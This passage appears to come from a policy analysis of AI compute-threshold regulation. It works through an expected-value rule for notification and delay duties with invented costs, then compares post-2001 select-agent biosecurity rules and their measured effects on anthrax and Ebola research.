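| Lowest p that justifies it | about 2% | about 17% |

The regulator should therefore ask for the notification and let the developer carry on. If the notification leads to a test whose result raises p to 25%, the expected gain from a delay becomes $12.5 million and the expected loss $7.5 million, so the delay is then worthwhile. This numerical example illustrates Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as an initial filter.

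The rule so far assumes that nobody loses anything when a regulator delays a hazardous model. That is wrong for a dual-use model, such as one that predicts how a virus will mutate. If B is the benefit lost by scrutinising a model that is both hazardous and useful, the rule becomes

p × (L − B) > (1 − p) × C

B may well be larger than C, because a model that predicts mutations accurately is more dangerous and more useful than one that predicts them badly. Suppose that delaying the accurate model by six months costs $30 million in illness that a vaccine would have prevented. At p = 25%, the expected gain falls to 0.25 × ($50 million − $30 million) = $5 million, which is less than the $7.5 million expected loss. The delay would be worthwhile only if p exceeded one third.

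If B is larger than L, the delay isn't justified even if the regulator is certain that the model is hazardous. The regulator would need a duty that averts much of the harm with a smaller B, such as limiting who can use the model. For the notification, B is only the cost of filing, so the answer doesn't change.

The same rule can help set a threshold. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 24 above 10²⁶, so lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would add 53 models. With the invented costs, and leaving B aside, requiring notifications for all 53 would be worthwhile if at least two of the models were hazardous. One would not be enough, because the $1 million of harm averted is slightly less than the $1.04 million that the other 52 developers would spend. Delaying all 53 by six months would be worthwhile only if at least nine were hazardous.

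In practice, people mostly disagree about p and L. Someone who thinks a hazardous model could start a pandemic might put L at $10 billion for the six-month delay, and the delay would then be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.1%. Someone else could accept every cost figure and still oppose the delay because they think such a pandemic is very unlikely.

L also falls if a fixed threshold brings in more reports while the regulator's staff stays the same, because each report gets less attention.

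No regulator appears to have published such a calculation for an AI compute threshold. The Commerce Department estimated the paperwork portion of C for its proposed rule but gave no figures for p or L.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

Biologists have some experience of the burden of security rules. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as dangerous. A 2002 law required laboratories that held them to register with the government, meet security requirements and submit staff names and fingerprints for vetting.

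*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the two laws, counting how many papers each million dollars of American research funding produced. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
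|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. Dividing by that change leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola, a fairer measure of the change specific to the regulated fields.

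Even the smaller figures may reflect much more than the effect of the rules. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research rose sharply after the attacks, and new money often pays for buildings and training long before it produces papers. *Klebsiella* is a poor control if its funding did not rise similarly. In *Pathogen Security* (2015), a review of the rules, Stephen Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research scientists were doing, the rising price of laboratory animals, or universities' growing use of grants to pay salaries. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the select-agent programme, and he had co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework, so he had reasons to defend it. His objections are still sound. The headline of The Scientist's news story about the study, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, is stronger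 than the data can support.

More encouragingly, the number of papers on both pathogens rose after 2002, new scientists entered the field, and more institutions took part. But many of the newcomers soon left, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for some anthrax research. In interviews, scientists told Dias and colleagues that the rules had slowed their partnerships but not ended them, and nearly all complained about the paperwork.

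Morse also cites a 2004–2005 survey in which about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, which suggests that scientists can support regulation and still resent its cost.

The benefits are no easier to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents. None involved a theft, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules.

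For years the programme also treated every listed agent alike, although some were much more dangerous than others. Government advisers complained that this made legitimate work on the less dangerous agents difficult. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the agents that posed the greatest risk. They chose 13, and laboratories holding them had to add stricter security. The list still determined who had to register, but the strictest requirements now depended on a closer assessment of each agent's danger.

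For AI, the study is a better guide to the effects of heavy duties than of reporting requirements. Select-agent laboratories had to vet their staff, secure their buildings and accept inspections. A developer that files a quarterly notice has no comparable burden, so it would be absurd to expect the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 to triple research costs. The proposed controls on pathogen data are a closer parallel, since they would require vaccine researchers to get approval and use a secure computing environment.

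Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, asked researchers and laboratory managers about losses that a count of papers misses. Some institutions had given up select-agent research because of the expense. Others had cut the number of people in their programmes or hosted fewer visiting scientists, so fewer students learned the work. Delays also pushed some researchers towards subjects that the rules did not cover. These accounts come from a limited number of people subject to the rules. Berger and colleagues did not try to quantify these indirect effects, and found "little, if any" quantitative data on them.

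The time spent on screening and documentation is easy to overlook. An institution that screens research proposals has to read every one, including the many that turn out to be outside the rules. Claiming an exemption also takes work, because somebody has to document it. A university that relies on New York's research exemption, or a company that tries to rebut the European presumption of systemic risk, would have to do this kind of work even if it succeeded.

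Researchers could repeat the select-agent study for AI by comparing developers just above a threshold with similar ones just below it, before and after a rule takes effect. Dias and colleagues could collect their data afterwards because papers and grants leave public records. Staff hours, postponed releases and cancelled training runs mostly leave no such records, so researchers would have to start asking developers about them before the rule takes effect. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, so less than a month remains to start.
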